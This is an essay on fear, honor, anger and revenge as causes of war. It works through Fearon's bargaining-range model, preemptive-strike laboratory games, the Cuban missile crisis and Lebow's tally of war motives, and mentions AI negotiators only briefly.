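# Fear, Honor, Anger and Revenge as Causes of War, and What Changes When the Agents Are AI Systems

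## Why war is a puzzle and where emotion enters

Writers have named emotion among the causes of war since antiquity. The best-known list of motives comes from Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BC). In *The Outbreak of the Peloponnesian War*, he has Athenian envoys tell the Spartan assembly that Athens built its empire and would not give it up because of fear, honor and self-interest. Fear came first, they say, and honor and self-interest followed. By the time most of the subject cities hated Athens, letting them go no longer looked safe.

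The envoys do not offer the three motives as causes of the coming war, which Thucydides explains in his own voice. In Richard Crawley's translation, *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), he gives the real cause as the growth of Athenian power and the "alarm" it inspired in Sparta. A modern translation, *The War of the Peloponnesians and the Athenians*, has "fear" instead of "alarm". The Corinthians, who wanted Sparta to fight, made a different argument at the assembly, that peace lasts longest for people who show "their determination not to submit to injustice".

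Some modern writers hold that states and armed groups fight out of fear, wounded honor, humiliation and the wish for revenge. Others hold that the same emotions keep the peace, because an agent known for retaliating in anger is dangerous to attack. The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence too, since an AI system that plans or negotiates for a government might lack these emotions, or might have acquired something in training that affects its behavior in the same way. To judge either possibility, we need to know what emotion adds to an account of war that leaves it out.

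### The cost of war and the bargaining range

Fear of Athens explains why Spartans wanted a weaker Athens, but not why they fought for one instead of bargaining. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon made this the central puzzle of the subject. War destroys lives and wealth, and the two sides could have avoided those losses by agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the fighting ended in. Some peaceful division should therefore suit both better than war, so to explain a war well, we have to identify what stopped them from reaching one.

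Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that this view has displaced the older one in widely used textbooks. Scholars used to consider a war explained once they had found the motive. On the newer view, a conflict of interest is necessary for war but never enough, since most states with real quarrels do not go to war over them.

In a simple example, states A and B dispute a prize worth 100 to each. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes the whole prize, and the war costs each side 10.

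- War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A.
- War is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B.

A will refuse any share below 50. B will refuse any share below 30, so A can get at most 70. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to fighting. These splits form the bargaining range, and its width of 20 equals the total cost of the war. Fearon gives the general form of this result. If the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

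A change in relative strength shifts the range without narrowing it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range runs from 80 to 100, and B gets a much worse deal, but war is no more likely. This result assumes that the prize is divisible, that there is one true probability of victory, and that neither side has a taste for gambling. Fearon thinks few leaders have had that taste, with Hitler as a possible exception.

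### Three reasons why rational states might still fight

Private information is one of Fearon's answers. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and each has reason to bluff, because a state that looks stronger gets better terms. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved. They could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing explanation of how Japan meant to win would have given the plan away.

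Two states can also fail to reach a peaceful deal even when they know everything about each other. In a commitment problem, a deal or threat fails because one side will later have reason not to carry it out. A rising state may promise to stay moderate, but once it is strong it can reopen the bargain, so its declining rival may prefer to fight now. The same problem arises when striking first brings a large advantage, or when the disputed territory would make its holder stronger.

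Fearon puts less weight on indivisible goods. If two princes claim one throne, there may be no split inside the bargaining range. But states can usually pay compensation, link one issue to another, or leave the matter to chance, as Mafia families have done with lotteries for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A and B could avoid the losses of war by drawing lots for the throne at odds of six to four, but the loser would have reason to reject the result.

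None of the three answers involves emotion because of how Fearon framed the question. He acknowledged that wars can also happen because leaders are irrational, or because they enjoy the benefits while others suffer the harm, but he set both explanations aside to see how much of war he could explain without them.

### When one side wants to hurt the other

Fearon writes that war is always wasteful unless states enjoy fighting "for its own sake, as a consumption good". He does not pursue this exception, but revenge comes close to fitting it, because revenge is harm done in return for a wrong and wanted for its own sake.

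Suppose that A has wronged B in the past, and that B values hurting A in war at *r*, counted in the same units as the prize. War is now worth 30 + *r* to B, so B will accept a peaceful split only if A gets at most 70 − *r*. If *r* is 10, the range shrinks to splits that give A between 50 and 60. If *r* is 20, only an even split is left, and both sides are indifferent between that and war. If *r* exceeds 20, the total cost of war, no split satisfies both sides. At 25, B demands at least 55 and A at least 50, which together exceed the prize of 100. They would then fight even if both knew all these numbers and expected the other to keep its promises.

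The kind of ill will matters as much as its strength. Suppose B resents A's prosperity, feeling a loss of *k* for every unit that A ends up with, but has no special wish to see A suffer in battle. A poor settlement then hurts A just as a war would, so B can satisfy its resentment by bargaining. The bargaining range runs from 50 to 50 + 20/(1 + *k*), which narrows as *k* grows but never closes. Revenge can rule out every bargain only if B wants something that no settlement can supply, such as A's suffering in battle.

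The economist Christopher Blattman made this distinction in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours. He counted vengeance and glory among the "intangible incentives" for war, things a group values and can get only through violence. A trial, an apology or reparations might reopen the bargaining range, but only if B will accept them in place of violence.

### Where emotion can enter

Revenge changes what an agent wants, which rationalist theory does little to explain. Gottfried and Trager (2016) point out in *A Preference for War* that leading rationalist theorists deliberately leave the origin of preferences to others. The term *r* can stand for any emotion that puts a value on fighting itself. Honor may belong here as much as anger does. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow counted the motives behind modern wars and found standing much more often than security. A leader who does not feel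 the emotion may still have to take *r* into account because voters feel it. In Lehmann's model in *Fairness preferences as a cause of inefficient war*, a politician facing re-election must choose between buying off an enemy and hunting the enemy down, knowing that some voters feel strongly that the enemy deserves punishment.

Emotion can also change what an agent believes. Suppose that in the original example, without revenge, national pride persuades B that its chance of winning is 0.7 when it is really 0.4. B now values war at 60 and A still values it at 50, so no split satisfies both. The same is true whenever B puts its chances above 0.6. Fearon treats disagreement about the chances of winning as rational only when it rests on private information, but he grants that emotional commitments can bias military estimates. He quotes the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who attributed optimism on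 the eve of war to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact".

Strong emotion does not always push people toward war, though. In *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017) had people bargain in a laboratory while sensors recorded skin conductance, a measure of arousal. As the theory predicts, participants rejected offers when they expected the other side to grow stronger. Rejecting an offer for this reason, like deciding to fight a preventive war, requires looking ahead and working backwards, and aroused participants did this less well. Renshon, Lee and Tingley conclude that aroused people are less prone to commitment problems. It is uncertain how far this applies to a cabinet with staff and several days to think.

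An enraged B might also ignore its own losses. War is then worth 40 to B instead of 30, and the range shrinks to splits that give A between 50 and 60. If A ignores its losses as well, only the split of 60 to 40 remains. Indifference to losses cannot close the range by itself, but with no margin for error left, the slightest overconfidence on either side is enough for war. Recklessness alone is poor evidence of passion, because the arithmetic is the same for a calm dictator who sends other people to die.

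Finally, emotion can determine whether an agent carries out a threat. Suppose A offers B a share of 35 and war is worth only 30 to B. B's threat to fight over the offer is a bluff that A can ignore. Now suppose B is angry and values hurting A at 10. War is then worth 40 to B, so B will fight if offered 35. If A knows this, it will raise its offer to at least 40, and B will get better terms without a war. In this case, anger acts as a commitment device, meaning anything that makes an agent carry out a threat or promise it would otherwise have reason to drop. But if A mistakes B for a purely calculating opponent and stays at 35, the same anger causes a war.

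### What the emotions are

Psychologists commonly use the word "emotion" to mean a fairly brief response to an event that a person judges to matter. An emotion redirects attention, alters the state of the body and prepares the person to act in a certain way, such as attacking in anger or fleeing in fear. This readiness is called an action tendency, and people often stop themselves from acting on it.

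Fear, anger and humiliation rest on different judgments. Fear is a response to a harm that may still come. It prepares people to escape or protect themselves, and sometimes to attack when escape looks impossible. Anger is a response to a harm or slight that someone else has inflicted, apparently on purpose and without right, and it prepares people to punish the offender. Humiliation is the experience of being unjustly lowered in one's own eyes or those of others. How it leads people to act is harder to state, since some withdraw and others strike back to recover their standing.

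A general who sees foreign troops gather at the border has reason to be afraid. If the neighboring country then seizes a ship in breach of a treaty, anger is the likelier response. If it makes the foreign minister apologize on television for protesting, the minister is humiliated. One crisis can easily produce all three emotions, but they call for different remedies. A promise to withdraw the troops, for example, does not address the minister's humiliation.

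Anger also differs from hatred. In *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) argue that an angry person still hopes to change the offender's behavior, while a person who hates has given up on that and wants the enemy weakened or gone. They cite an experiment on the Arab-Israeli conflict in which participants became more willing to compromise when researchers made them angry, and less willing when researchers induced hatred. In the example, an angry B may have a low *r* or none, and may only be demanding a better offer. McDermott and her coauthors reserve the word revenge for hateful, disproportionate retaliation. This is narrower than ordinary usage, in which an angry person can also want revenge, and that revenge can be proportionate.

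### The motive and the function

What a person wants while feeling an emotion can differ from the reason humans have that emotion. People eat sugar because it tastes good, and it probably tastes good because calories helped their ancestors survive. McDermott and colleagues apply the same distinction to revenge. The avenger's immediate motive is the satisfaction of making the offender suffer. The evolved function, they argue, is deterrence, because others learned to leave alone people who reliably struck back without weighing the consequences. Anger may have a function of its own. According to UC Santa Barbara, *Formidability and the Logic of Human Anger*, a study by Aaron Sell and colleagues, supports the view that anger is a "nonconscious bargaining system" that switches on when someone gives one's welfare too little weight.

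The evidence that people seek revenge because they expect it to feel good is better than the evidence that revenge persisted because it deters. McDermott and colleagues cite brain studies in which the prospect of retaliation activated reward centers, and other studies in which most people felt worse after retaliating. The pleasure that drives revenge therefore seems to be largely anticipated. As evidence that revenge serves to deter, they note that chimpanzees and bonobos also retaliate and infer that the habit is at least five to seven million years old, but its age doesn't show that deterrence preserved it.

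Evolution could also have favored a taste for fighting for reasons other than deterrence. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2015) models small sets of rivals, such as neighboring countries. The preferences that survive in the model lead players to reject some peaceful settlements that self-interested players would accept. One reason such preferences can survive in a small population is that a rival's loss improves a player's relative position.

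Even if revenge evolved because it deterred attackers, that does not guarantee good results now. According to McDermott and colleagues, the psychology of revenge took shape in communities that rarely exceeded 150 people, where an attacker would usually have known whom he was provoking. Leaders with the same psychology now command armies and nuclear weapons against opponents they may never have met.

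States do not have feelings, so "Sparta feared Athens" is shorthand for what leaders, officials and citizens felt and for the institutions that turned those feelings into a decision. Blattman doubts that hot anger often carries through to a state's decisions, because bureaucracies filter it and long wars outlast it. He does, however, count a lasting desire for vengeance among the causes of war.

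## Fear as a reason to strike first and to hold back

In Thucydides's account, fear made Athens hold on to its empire and made Sparta fight. A government cannot move its country away from a threat, as a frightened person often can, so it has to protect itself some other way, such as by attacking first. But fear also makes governments wait or back down.

### How fear leads to attack

Suppose again that a general sees foreign troops gather at the border. They may have come for an exercise or for an invasion. Fear draws the general's attention to whatever looks dangerous, so an invasion comes to seem more likely or closer. Waiting then looks worse, because each day gives the other army another chance to move first. If the general also believes that whichever side attacks first will suffer much less, attacking starts to look like defense. Officers across the border can see the general's preparations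 and reason in the same way.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem on a smaller scale, in an example retold in *The Value of Hope* (Chipman, 2017). A homeowner goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather walk away, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Fear can lead a state to strike first by raising its estimate of the chance that it will be attacked. Suppose a state loses *c* if it strikes first, which ends the danger, and *L* if it waits and is attacked, which happens with probability *q*. The expected loss from waiting is *qL*, so striking first has the smaller expected loss whenever *q* exceeds *c*/*L*. If *c* is 10 and *L* is 100, the threshold is 10 percent. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 5 percent will wait, but will strike if fear pushes that estimate up to 15 percent.

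Officials can overestimate *q* without visible panic. *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations* (Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues, 2017) draws on Philip Tetlock's research on expert forecasts to report that experts often overrate threats because they can imagine how a conflict would come about. Its example is a remark by Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, about a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon: "we have to treat it as a certainty." *L* may have been so large in this case that the threshold was below 1 percent, but a rule that treats every small chance as a certainty also leaves out *c*, which may be a war.

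### Fighting now because the rival will be stronger later

The general at the border expects an attack soon, but a government may also fight a rival that has no plans to attack, only because the rival is growing more powerful. An article in Military Strategy Magazine about calls to bomb North Korean missile sites distinguishes this preventive attack from a preemptive one, which is launched when the enemy is about to strike. Shifting power creates a commitment problem, which gives a government a reason for a preventive attack even if it feels no emotion.

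Suppose A and B dispute a territory that will yield 100 a year for four years. A war costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the territory for the whole period. A would win with probability 0.6 this year, but 0.9 from next year on.

- If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150.
- If B keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year, and only if A gives up everything.
- Next year A could secure 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 of the remaining 300 by fighting, so B cannot hope for more than 40 after that.

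Peace is therefore worth at most 140 to B, and B gains more by fighting, even though it expects no attack and judges the odds correctly. A could not credibly promise to stay generous. But if the territory had only two years of income left, war would be worth 70 to B, and A could prevent it by giving B a large share this year.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) describes a laboratory game of this kind. In each of its two stages, a rising power makes an offer, and a declining power either accepts it or fights. A player in the declining role has the same reason to fight whether that player feels nervous or simply calculates the payoffs.

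Renshon and colleagues found that agitation makes people worse at this calculation, because B has to work out next year's settlement before it can see that it should fight now. Hafner-Burton and her coauthors interpret the result as a shift toward quick judgments and rules of thumb. In a second experiment, Renshon and colleagues added features that imitate institutional solutions to commitment problems, like those states might use to make promises binding, and found that these worked on individuals too.

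If the finding carries over to leaders, an agitated B might accept A's offer this year and regret it later, which would be a poor decision for B but would avoid a war. But the experiment measured arousal by skin conductance, which shows how strongly the body is reacting but not which emotion the person feels, so the result is evidence about agitation rather than fear specifically. The experiment also doesn't bear on the general at the border, who can want to shoot first without looking several moves ahead.

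### First-strike games

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, studied that situation with a simple game. Two strangers each receive 1,500 yen and sit at separate computers with a button on the screen. If neither presses it within 60 seconds, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. Nobody can make money by pressing, so a player who presses must either want the other to lose or expect the other to press.

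Simunovic and her colleagues separated fear from spite by changing who could strike. When both players could attack, about half did. When only one could, that player had nothing to fear, and just 1 of 26 attacked, even though acting on spite was at least as easy because the victim could not strike first.

Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the two-button game with 176 students and lower stakes. Each player began with 1,000 yen and stood to lose 500. This time 19 percent attacked. Afterwards, the researchers asked players how satisfied they would be with a successful attack and with mutual restraint. Of the 34 attackers, only 5 preferred the successful attack, while 17 preferred mutual restraint.

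Simunovic and her colleagues had also tested whether people attack outsiders more readily, and the 2017 study tested this again. It sorted students into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Students identified somewhat more with their own group, but 19.3 percent attacked whether the opponent came from their own group or the other one. In the earlier experiment the rates were 29 and 32 percent, a difference well within chance. Merely facing an opponent from another group was not enough to increase attacks, though the researchers point out that groups that share memories of past atrocities may behave differently.

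Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, reached a similar result with a longer game. Players earned money over many rounds and could "deactivate" each other in any round. Deactivation wiped out the victim's earnings, sharply reduced later ones and removed the victim's power to strike back. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found no pure nastiness, but a strong fear of nastiness in others.

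So people attacked to guard against a malice that hardly any of them had. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on these experiments, Simunovic goes further and says that players had "no reasonable expectation" that the opponent would want to attack. This is true if it refers to what the opponent could gain, but a player also has to consider how often opponents do attack, and many of the attackers were right about that.

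For a player who cares only about money and is exactly as quick as the opponent, waiting is worth an average of 1,500 − 1,000*q* yen, where *q* is the probability that the opponent presses. Pressing is worth 1,400 yen if the opponent holds back and an average of 950 if both press, since each is then equally likely to be first. Pressing therefore pays more on average once *q* exceeds about 18 percent. In the 2013 experiments between 30 and 50 percent of players pressed, so a calm player who knew this would have pressed too. The table shows the same comparison for the 2017 game and for a later version by Nir Halevy of Stanford University, which Chipman describes.

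| Game | Nobody strikes | First to strike | Other player | Break-even chance of attack | Actual attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first experiment | 1,500 yen | 1,400 yen | 500 yen | 18% | about 50% |
| Simunovic and colleagues, second experiment | 1,500 yen | 1,400 yen | 500 yen | 18% | 30% |
| Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi | 1,000 yen | 900 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |
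| Halevy's control group, in Chipman | $3.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 33% | 50% |

In three of the four rows, enough players attacked to make attacking worthwhile. Distrust had become self-fulfilling, and a player who held back because it seemed sensible would have lost money on average. The attackers misjudged their opponents only in the 2017 game, where an attack did less damage.

These games reveal little about greed, because attacking always costs the player money, whereas a real aggressor may gain territory or oil. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, note earlier findings that belonging to a group activates greed, so the low rate of unprovoked attack may not hold for states. The finding that only 1 player in 26 attacks a harmless opponent is therefore limited evidence that a state might make itself safer by disarming. Mifune, Simunovic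 and Yamagishi raise that possibility in connection with Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which restricts the country's use of military power. Supporters of the article think it promotes peace, and opponents think it would tempt enemies to intimidate Japan. The games cannot show which side is right, because players gain nothing by intimidating an opponent.

### Feeling afraid and expecting an attack

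Researchers describe the motive in these games as fear, but they varied whether the opponent could attack, and someone may expect an attack without feeling afraid. Answers to the 2017 questionnaire weakly suggest that expecting an attack matters more than feeling afraid. On a seven-point scale, attackers reported much more concern than other players that the partner would press first (5.5 against 3.7). The gap was about half as large when players rated how anxious this possibility made them (4.6 against 3.8). But the two questions were similar, and players answered both after the game, when attackers may have wanted to justify themselves.

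Men in that study also attacked more often than women (30 percent against 5 percent) but reported no more worry, so fear alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that women may have been less willing to harm someone over a small risk, or that men were overconfident about their speed. The 2013 experiments found no reliable difference between men and women, so the gap may not replicate.

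In one experiment, Halevy tried to induce fear and other emotions directly by having people recall an emotional episode from their own lives before they played. Of those who recalled a frightening episode, 49 percent attacked, compared with 50 percent of the control group and 51 percent of those who recalled a happy one. Only hope made a difference, lowering the rate to 31 percent. According to Chipman, Halevy concludes that a lack of hope predicts these attacks better than fear does.

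The experiment shows that a frightened mood does not by itself make people strike. It did not test fear of the opponent, because the players' fear came from an unrelated memory and gave them no reason to think an attack was more likely. When Halevy raised the actual risk of attack in other experiments, more people struck first, and in one of them lower hope accounted for part of the increase.

Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, found a similar gap between feeling and action in a basic group game, where a potential threat produced intense fear and hope but did not change how often people struck. Two further experiments made the groups more realistic, one by adding punishment and the other by adding leadership. People facing the threat again felt both emotions, but this time they tended to strike first.

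Together, the experiments give good evidence that people attack because they expect to be attacked, and much weaker evidence that the feeling of fear has a separate effect. Fear may still matter a great deal by making people more likely to expect an attack, but these games do not isolate that effect.

### Fear of the war itself

Besides fearing the enemy, leaders can fear war itself, whoever starts it, and that fear discourages a first strike. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis. In *The Shattered Crystal Ball* (1992), the psychologist James Blight argued that fear helped John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev find a way out, because both came to dread a nuclear war that neither had chosen.

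Kennedy learned on October 16, 1962, that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and at first he leaned toward an air strike. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and he chose a naval blockade instead, which he announced on October 22. Five days later a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had planned to bomb any site that shot down a plane, but Kennedy held back. That evening his brother Robert privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his own missiles in return for a public American pledge not to invade Cuba.

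These events fit Blight's argument, but they fit calm calculation just as well. A leader who felt no fear could have made the same choices by weighing a nuclear war against the removal of some missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's and Khrushchev's statements about the danger show that they took it seriously, but a calm leader would have done so too. We also remember the restraint of 1962 partly because it worked.

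In the same week, fear also created pressure to strike first. Fidel Castro expected an American attack within days and wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union should not let them use nuclear weapons first. Khrushchev understood this as a call for a first strike and rejected it.

### What tips fear toward attack or restraint

Castro and Khrushchev faced the same enemy in the same week, so the strength of their fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Whether striking first would have brought safety probably matters too. In the button game, striking first brings complete safety because the victim cannot retaliate. In 1962, a first strike by either side would probably have left the other with enough weapons to answer. The loss from striking, *c*, then includes the damage from retaliation and comes close to *L*, the loss from suffering the first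 blow. The threshold *c*/*L* approaches 100 percent, so only a leader who is nearly certain of an attack has reason to strike, and Castro was nearly certain of an invasion.

Weapons can therefore strengthen fear as a reason either to hold back or to strike first. Weapons that would survive a first strike raise *c*, which favors restraint, while weapons that are powerful but easy to destroy raise *L* more than *c*, which favors striking first. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008), a theoretical study, distinguishes predatory motives for attack from preemptive ones. It shows that weapons always deter when both sides have complete information, but may not when the two sides assess the situation differently and each must guess what the other will do.

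A way out also makes waiting less dangerous. Kennedy and Khrushchev could each offer something the other could accept, while Castro had no part in their bargain. The laboratory evidence is consistent with this. Hope reduced attacks in Halevy's experiment, and Abbink and de Haan found that mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably. Halevy points out that people feel hope mainly when they also have something to fear, so reassurance may work even where disarmament is not possible.

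The evidence that time encourages restraint is weaker. Nearly all the attackers in the 2013 game acted within the first second, before they could learn anything about the opponent, whereas Kennedy had six days before he announced the blockade, which gave him time to abandon his first idea. A longer crisis also lets leaders check whether the troops at the border really are on an exercise. But the games and the missile crisis differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show how much of Kennedy's restraint was due to time.

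Halevy thinks his results apply better to everyday relationships than to governments, whose procedures may override a passing emotion. But procedures do not always favor restraint. A military plan that depends on moving first can turn one official's mistaken warning into an attack, even when nobody else involved is afraid.

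## Honor and status as motives for war

The Athenian envoys at Sparta named honor right after fear. A believable guarantee of safety can calm fear. Wounded honor is harder to remedy because a state that feels slighted wants other states to treat it differently, and its rival may be unable or unwilling to make that happen.

Status is an actor's rank in the eyes of others, and one actor can gain it only as another loses it. Honor is a claim to respect that its holder feels bound to defend when someone challenges it. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, distinguish both from reputation, a belief about how an actor will behave based on its past behavior. A state can have a reputation for paying its debts or standing by its allies, but the reputation that matters most for war is one for resolve, meaning not backing down.

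### Why status is hard to bargain over

In the original example of a prize worth 100, A and B both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. Suppose B would lose face by giving way without a fight, and counts this as a loss of 15. B will then let A have at most 55, so the bargaining range shrinks to between 50 and 55. *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (Dafoe, 2012) models honor in the same way, as a loss from backing down once a state's reputation is at stake.

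Rank is relative, but that alone does not rule out a bargain. If A gains exactly the standing that B loses, A will accept as little as 35, because the prestige makes up the difference. The bargaining range then runs from 35 to 55, which is as wide as it was without any concern for status. The range closes if B's loss exceeds A's gain by more than 20, the total cost of the war. It also closes if both sides lose standing by compromising. Suppose A's public would resent a compromise, and this would cost A 15. A will then demand at least 65, while B will still concede no more than 55.

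Compensation can usually settle a dispute between two bargainers, but it can fail when the dispute is about respect. If A publicly pays B to defer, everyone learns that B's deference can be bought. If each increase in the payment lowers B's standing by an equal amount, no sum will be enough. A gentleman in a dueling society faced the same problem, because taking money to forget an insult would have confirmed it.

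Secrecy solves part of the problem. Dafoe and his coauthors note that a humiliation does much less damage when the people who saw it do not know whether anyone else did. In 1962, Kennedy promised privately to remove American missiles from Turkey, which let him make a concession without appearing to make one.

Status depends on beliefs that everyone knows everyone else holds, so a state cannot raise its status in secret. A rival cannot grant it on its own either, because third parties also have to recognize it. To move up, a state has to change many governments' expectations at once. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that this may take a dramatic event, such as a military victory over a higher-ranked state. War can therefore raise a state's status when a settlement between the two rivals would not, though institutions sometimes provide a peaceful alternative. A permanent seat on the UN Security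 Council, for example, gives its holder a recognized rank that does not depend on winning the next crisis.

Recognizing another state's status can also create problems for the state that grants it, even when the gesture looks purely symbolic. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* examines why the United States denied Japan's claims to equal status in the decades before the Second World War. It suggests that a government may refuse such claims because it is anxious about its own position, because it has other interests that conflict with the rights that come with the status, or because it fears that recognition would discredit ideas on which order at home and abroad depends. American immigration law at the time rested on a racial hierarchy, which would have been hard to reconcile with treating Japan as an equal.

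### Respect as an end and respect as protection

Some leaders refuse to back down because they find yielding shameful, others because yielding may invite the next challenge. Concern for status and reputation is intrinsic in the first case, where leaders value respect for its own sake, and instrumental in the second, where they value it as a means to safety or influence. Both kinds of leader will sacrifice more to win a dispute than the disputed thing is worth.

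Real decisions often mix the two. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) cites a 1965 memo by the Pentagon official John McNaughton, who put 70 percent of the case for staying in Vietnam on protecting America's reputation. He listed as a single aim both avoiding a humiliating defeat and preserving the country's reputation as a guarantor of its allies.

Dafoe and his coauthors consider the debate over which motive dominates largely futile, and they explain why the usual evidence does not settle it. Researchers often cite differences in concern for honor between cultures and individuals, but these could arise even among leaders who want a reputation only for its benefits, since they may disagree about how large the benefits are. A disastrous result proves little, because leaders can make a reasonable decision on the information they have and still be unlucky. Even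 suicidal retaliation could be part of a policy that made sense beforehand, if the certainty of retaliation was supposed to prevent the attack.

Still, the two motives should lead to different behavior when a reputation stops being useful. A leader who is about to leave office has less to gain personally from looking tough, so an instrumental concern for reputation should fade toward the end of a term, while an intrinsic one should not. Dafoe compared the same leaders earlier and later in their time in office, and found that they behaved as though reputation mattered more to them early on. An instrumental concern should also grow with the number of future challengers. Dafoe and his coauthors report that Todd Sechser found states more likely to resist threats from challengers they would probably face again, such as powerful neighbors. This is weaker evidence, because giving in to a powerful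 neighbor may be more dangerous regardless of reputation.

Both findings suggest that some of the concern is instrumental, but they do not show that all of it is. To find the intrinsic part, a researcher would look for leaders who refuse to yield even when they are about to retire, expect no further challenge and could give way in secret. Secrecy is a useful test for honor, which a person may feel bound to defend even when nobody is watching, but it is less useful for status, because someone who enjoys high rank for its own sake still needs other people to recognize it.

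When people keep caring about honor after it has stopped being useful, that is another sign that they value it for its own sake. Honor tends to be strong where property is easy to steal and the law is weak, as in herding societies, because a man known to defend his animals fiercely is less likely to lose them. Dafoe argues that in the American South the concern with honor has long outlasted those conditions. He cites experiments by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, in which insulted Southerners became more upset than other Americans, behaved more aggressively and more often thought that the insult had made them look weak.

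Reputations also may not form as leaders expect. Dafoe and colleagues review three studies of historical documents, by Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press, which found little evidence that governments judged an opponent's credibility by its conduct in earlier crises. If that is right, some leaders have fought to build a protective reputation that never formed, and an outsider could easily mistake their error for pride. But the documents may mislead, since officials rarely write down what everyone in the room already knows. Leaders who worry about their reputation also avoid the retreats that would show whether retreating harms it.

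### Lebow's count of wars since 1648

*Why Nations Fight* (Lebow, 2012) summarizes Lebow's book of the same name, in which he tried to establish how often each motive has led to war. He borrows Plato and Aristotle's idea that people have three basic drives: appetite, reason and spirit. Spirit is the need for self-esteem, which people satisfy by excelling at whatever their society admires. In his account, people who run a state or identify with it feel better about themselves when it wins and feel slights against it as their own.

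Lebow's data set covers the 94 interstate wars since 1648 that involved a great power, or a rising power that hoped to become one, and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. For each war, he identified the state or states that started it and coded their motives as security, material advantage, standing (his word for status), revenge, or an "other" category that includes domestic politics.

| Motive of the initiators | Wars | Share of the 94 |
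|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 66% |
| Security | 19 | 20% |
| Revenge | 11 | 12% |
| Material interest | 8 | 9% |

The four counts add up to 100 for 94 wars because some wars had several motives. The 62 wars counted under standing include some in which it was only a secondary motive. Dafoe writes that Lebow coded standing or revenge as the prime motive in 73 wars, the sum of 62 and 11, but Lebow's own summary does not support the word "prime". It is also unclear from the summary whether the 19 security wars include those in which security was a secondary motive. If they do not, the table exaggerates the gap between standing and security.

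Lebow also counts only the motives of the states that started the wars. He says security was a primary concern of every state that came under attack, so the table does not show that security matters little in world politics. His revenge category is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. His 2010 book, *Why Nations Fight*, describes revenge as an attempt to get even with states that had earlier seized territory.

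If the figures are roughly right, they challenge the view that shifts in power cause wars, including Thucydides's version of it. According to a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, *Why Nations Fight by Richard Ned Lebow* (2011), Lebow proposes, among other things, that rising and dominant powers rarely fight each other and that both prefer to attack declining ones. A state that attacks a declining rival is hardly acting from fear of that rival's future power. The reviewer, Christopher Coker of the London School of Economics, agrees with Lebow that the book is a more systematic study of the causes of war than any before it.

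Eric Moody of the US Air Force Academy, reviewing *Why Nations Fight* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, doubts that anyone can recover leaders' motives from secondary sources centuries after their deaths. When Frederick II of Prussia seized the rich Austrian province of Silesia in 1740, for example, he gained land, revenue and glory, and someone coding the war has to decide which he wanted most. An Austrian war to recover Silesia would fit revenge as Lebow defines it, but it would fit security and material interest just as well.

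Leaders' own words do not settle such cases, because leaders have reasons to misstate their motives and the meaning of words like "honor" has changed over the centuries. A historian who takes a king's talk of glory at face value will attribute many wars to standing. Lebow's ranking could hold despite a fair number of misclassified wars, but if a third of the 62 wars attributed to standing really belonged under security, the two motives would be about equal, at 41 and 40.

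Moody also objects that Lebow ran no tests of statistical significance. Lebow replies that his data include every relevant war, so he need not ask whether a sample represents some larger set. That is a fair answer about sampling, since a significance test can show how easily chance in drawing a sample could produce a pattern, and Lebow drew no sample. Such a test also would not have corrected any miscoded motives.

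The more serious gap is that the data contain no crises that ended peacefully. If leaders cared about standing in 66 percent of wars and also in 66 percent of the crises they settled, standing would be a common concern but would not make a crisis more likely to end in war. If the second figure were 20 percent, standing would look like an important cause. Dafoe and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from studies that look only at wars or crises, and Lebow's totals are open to that criticism. According to Moody, the book makes no causal claims. But in his summary Lebow writes that there can be "little doubt" that the spirit is the principal cause of war, and a count of motives cannot support that claim.

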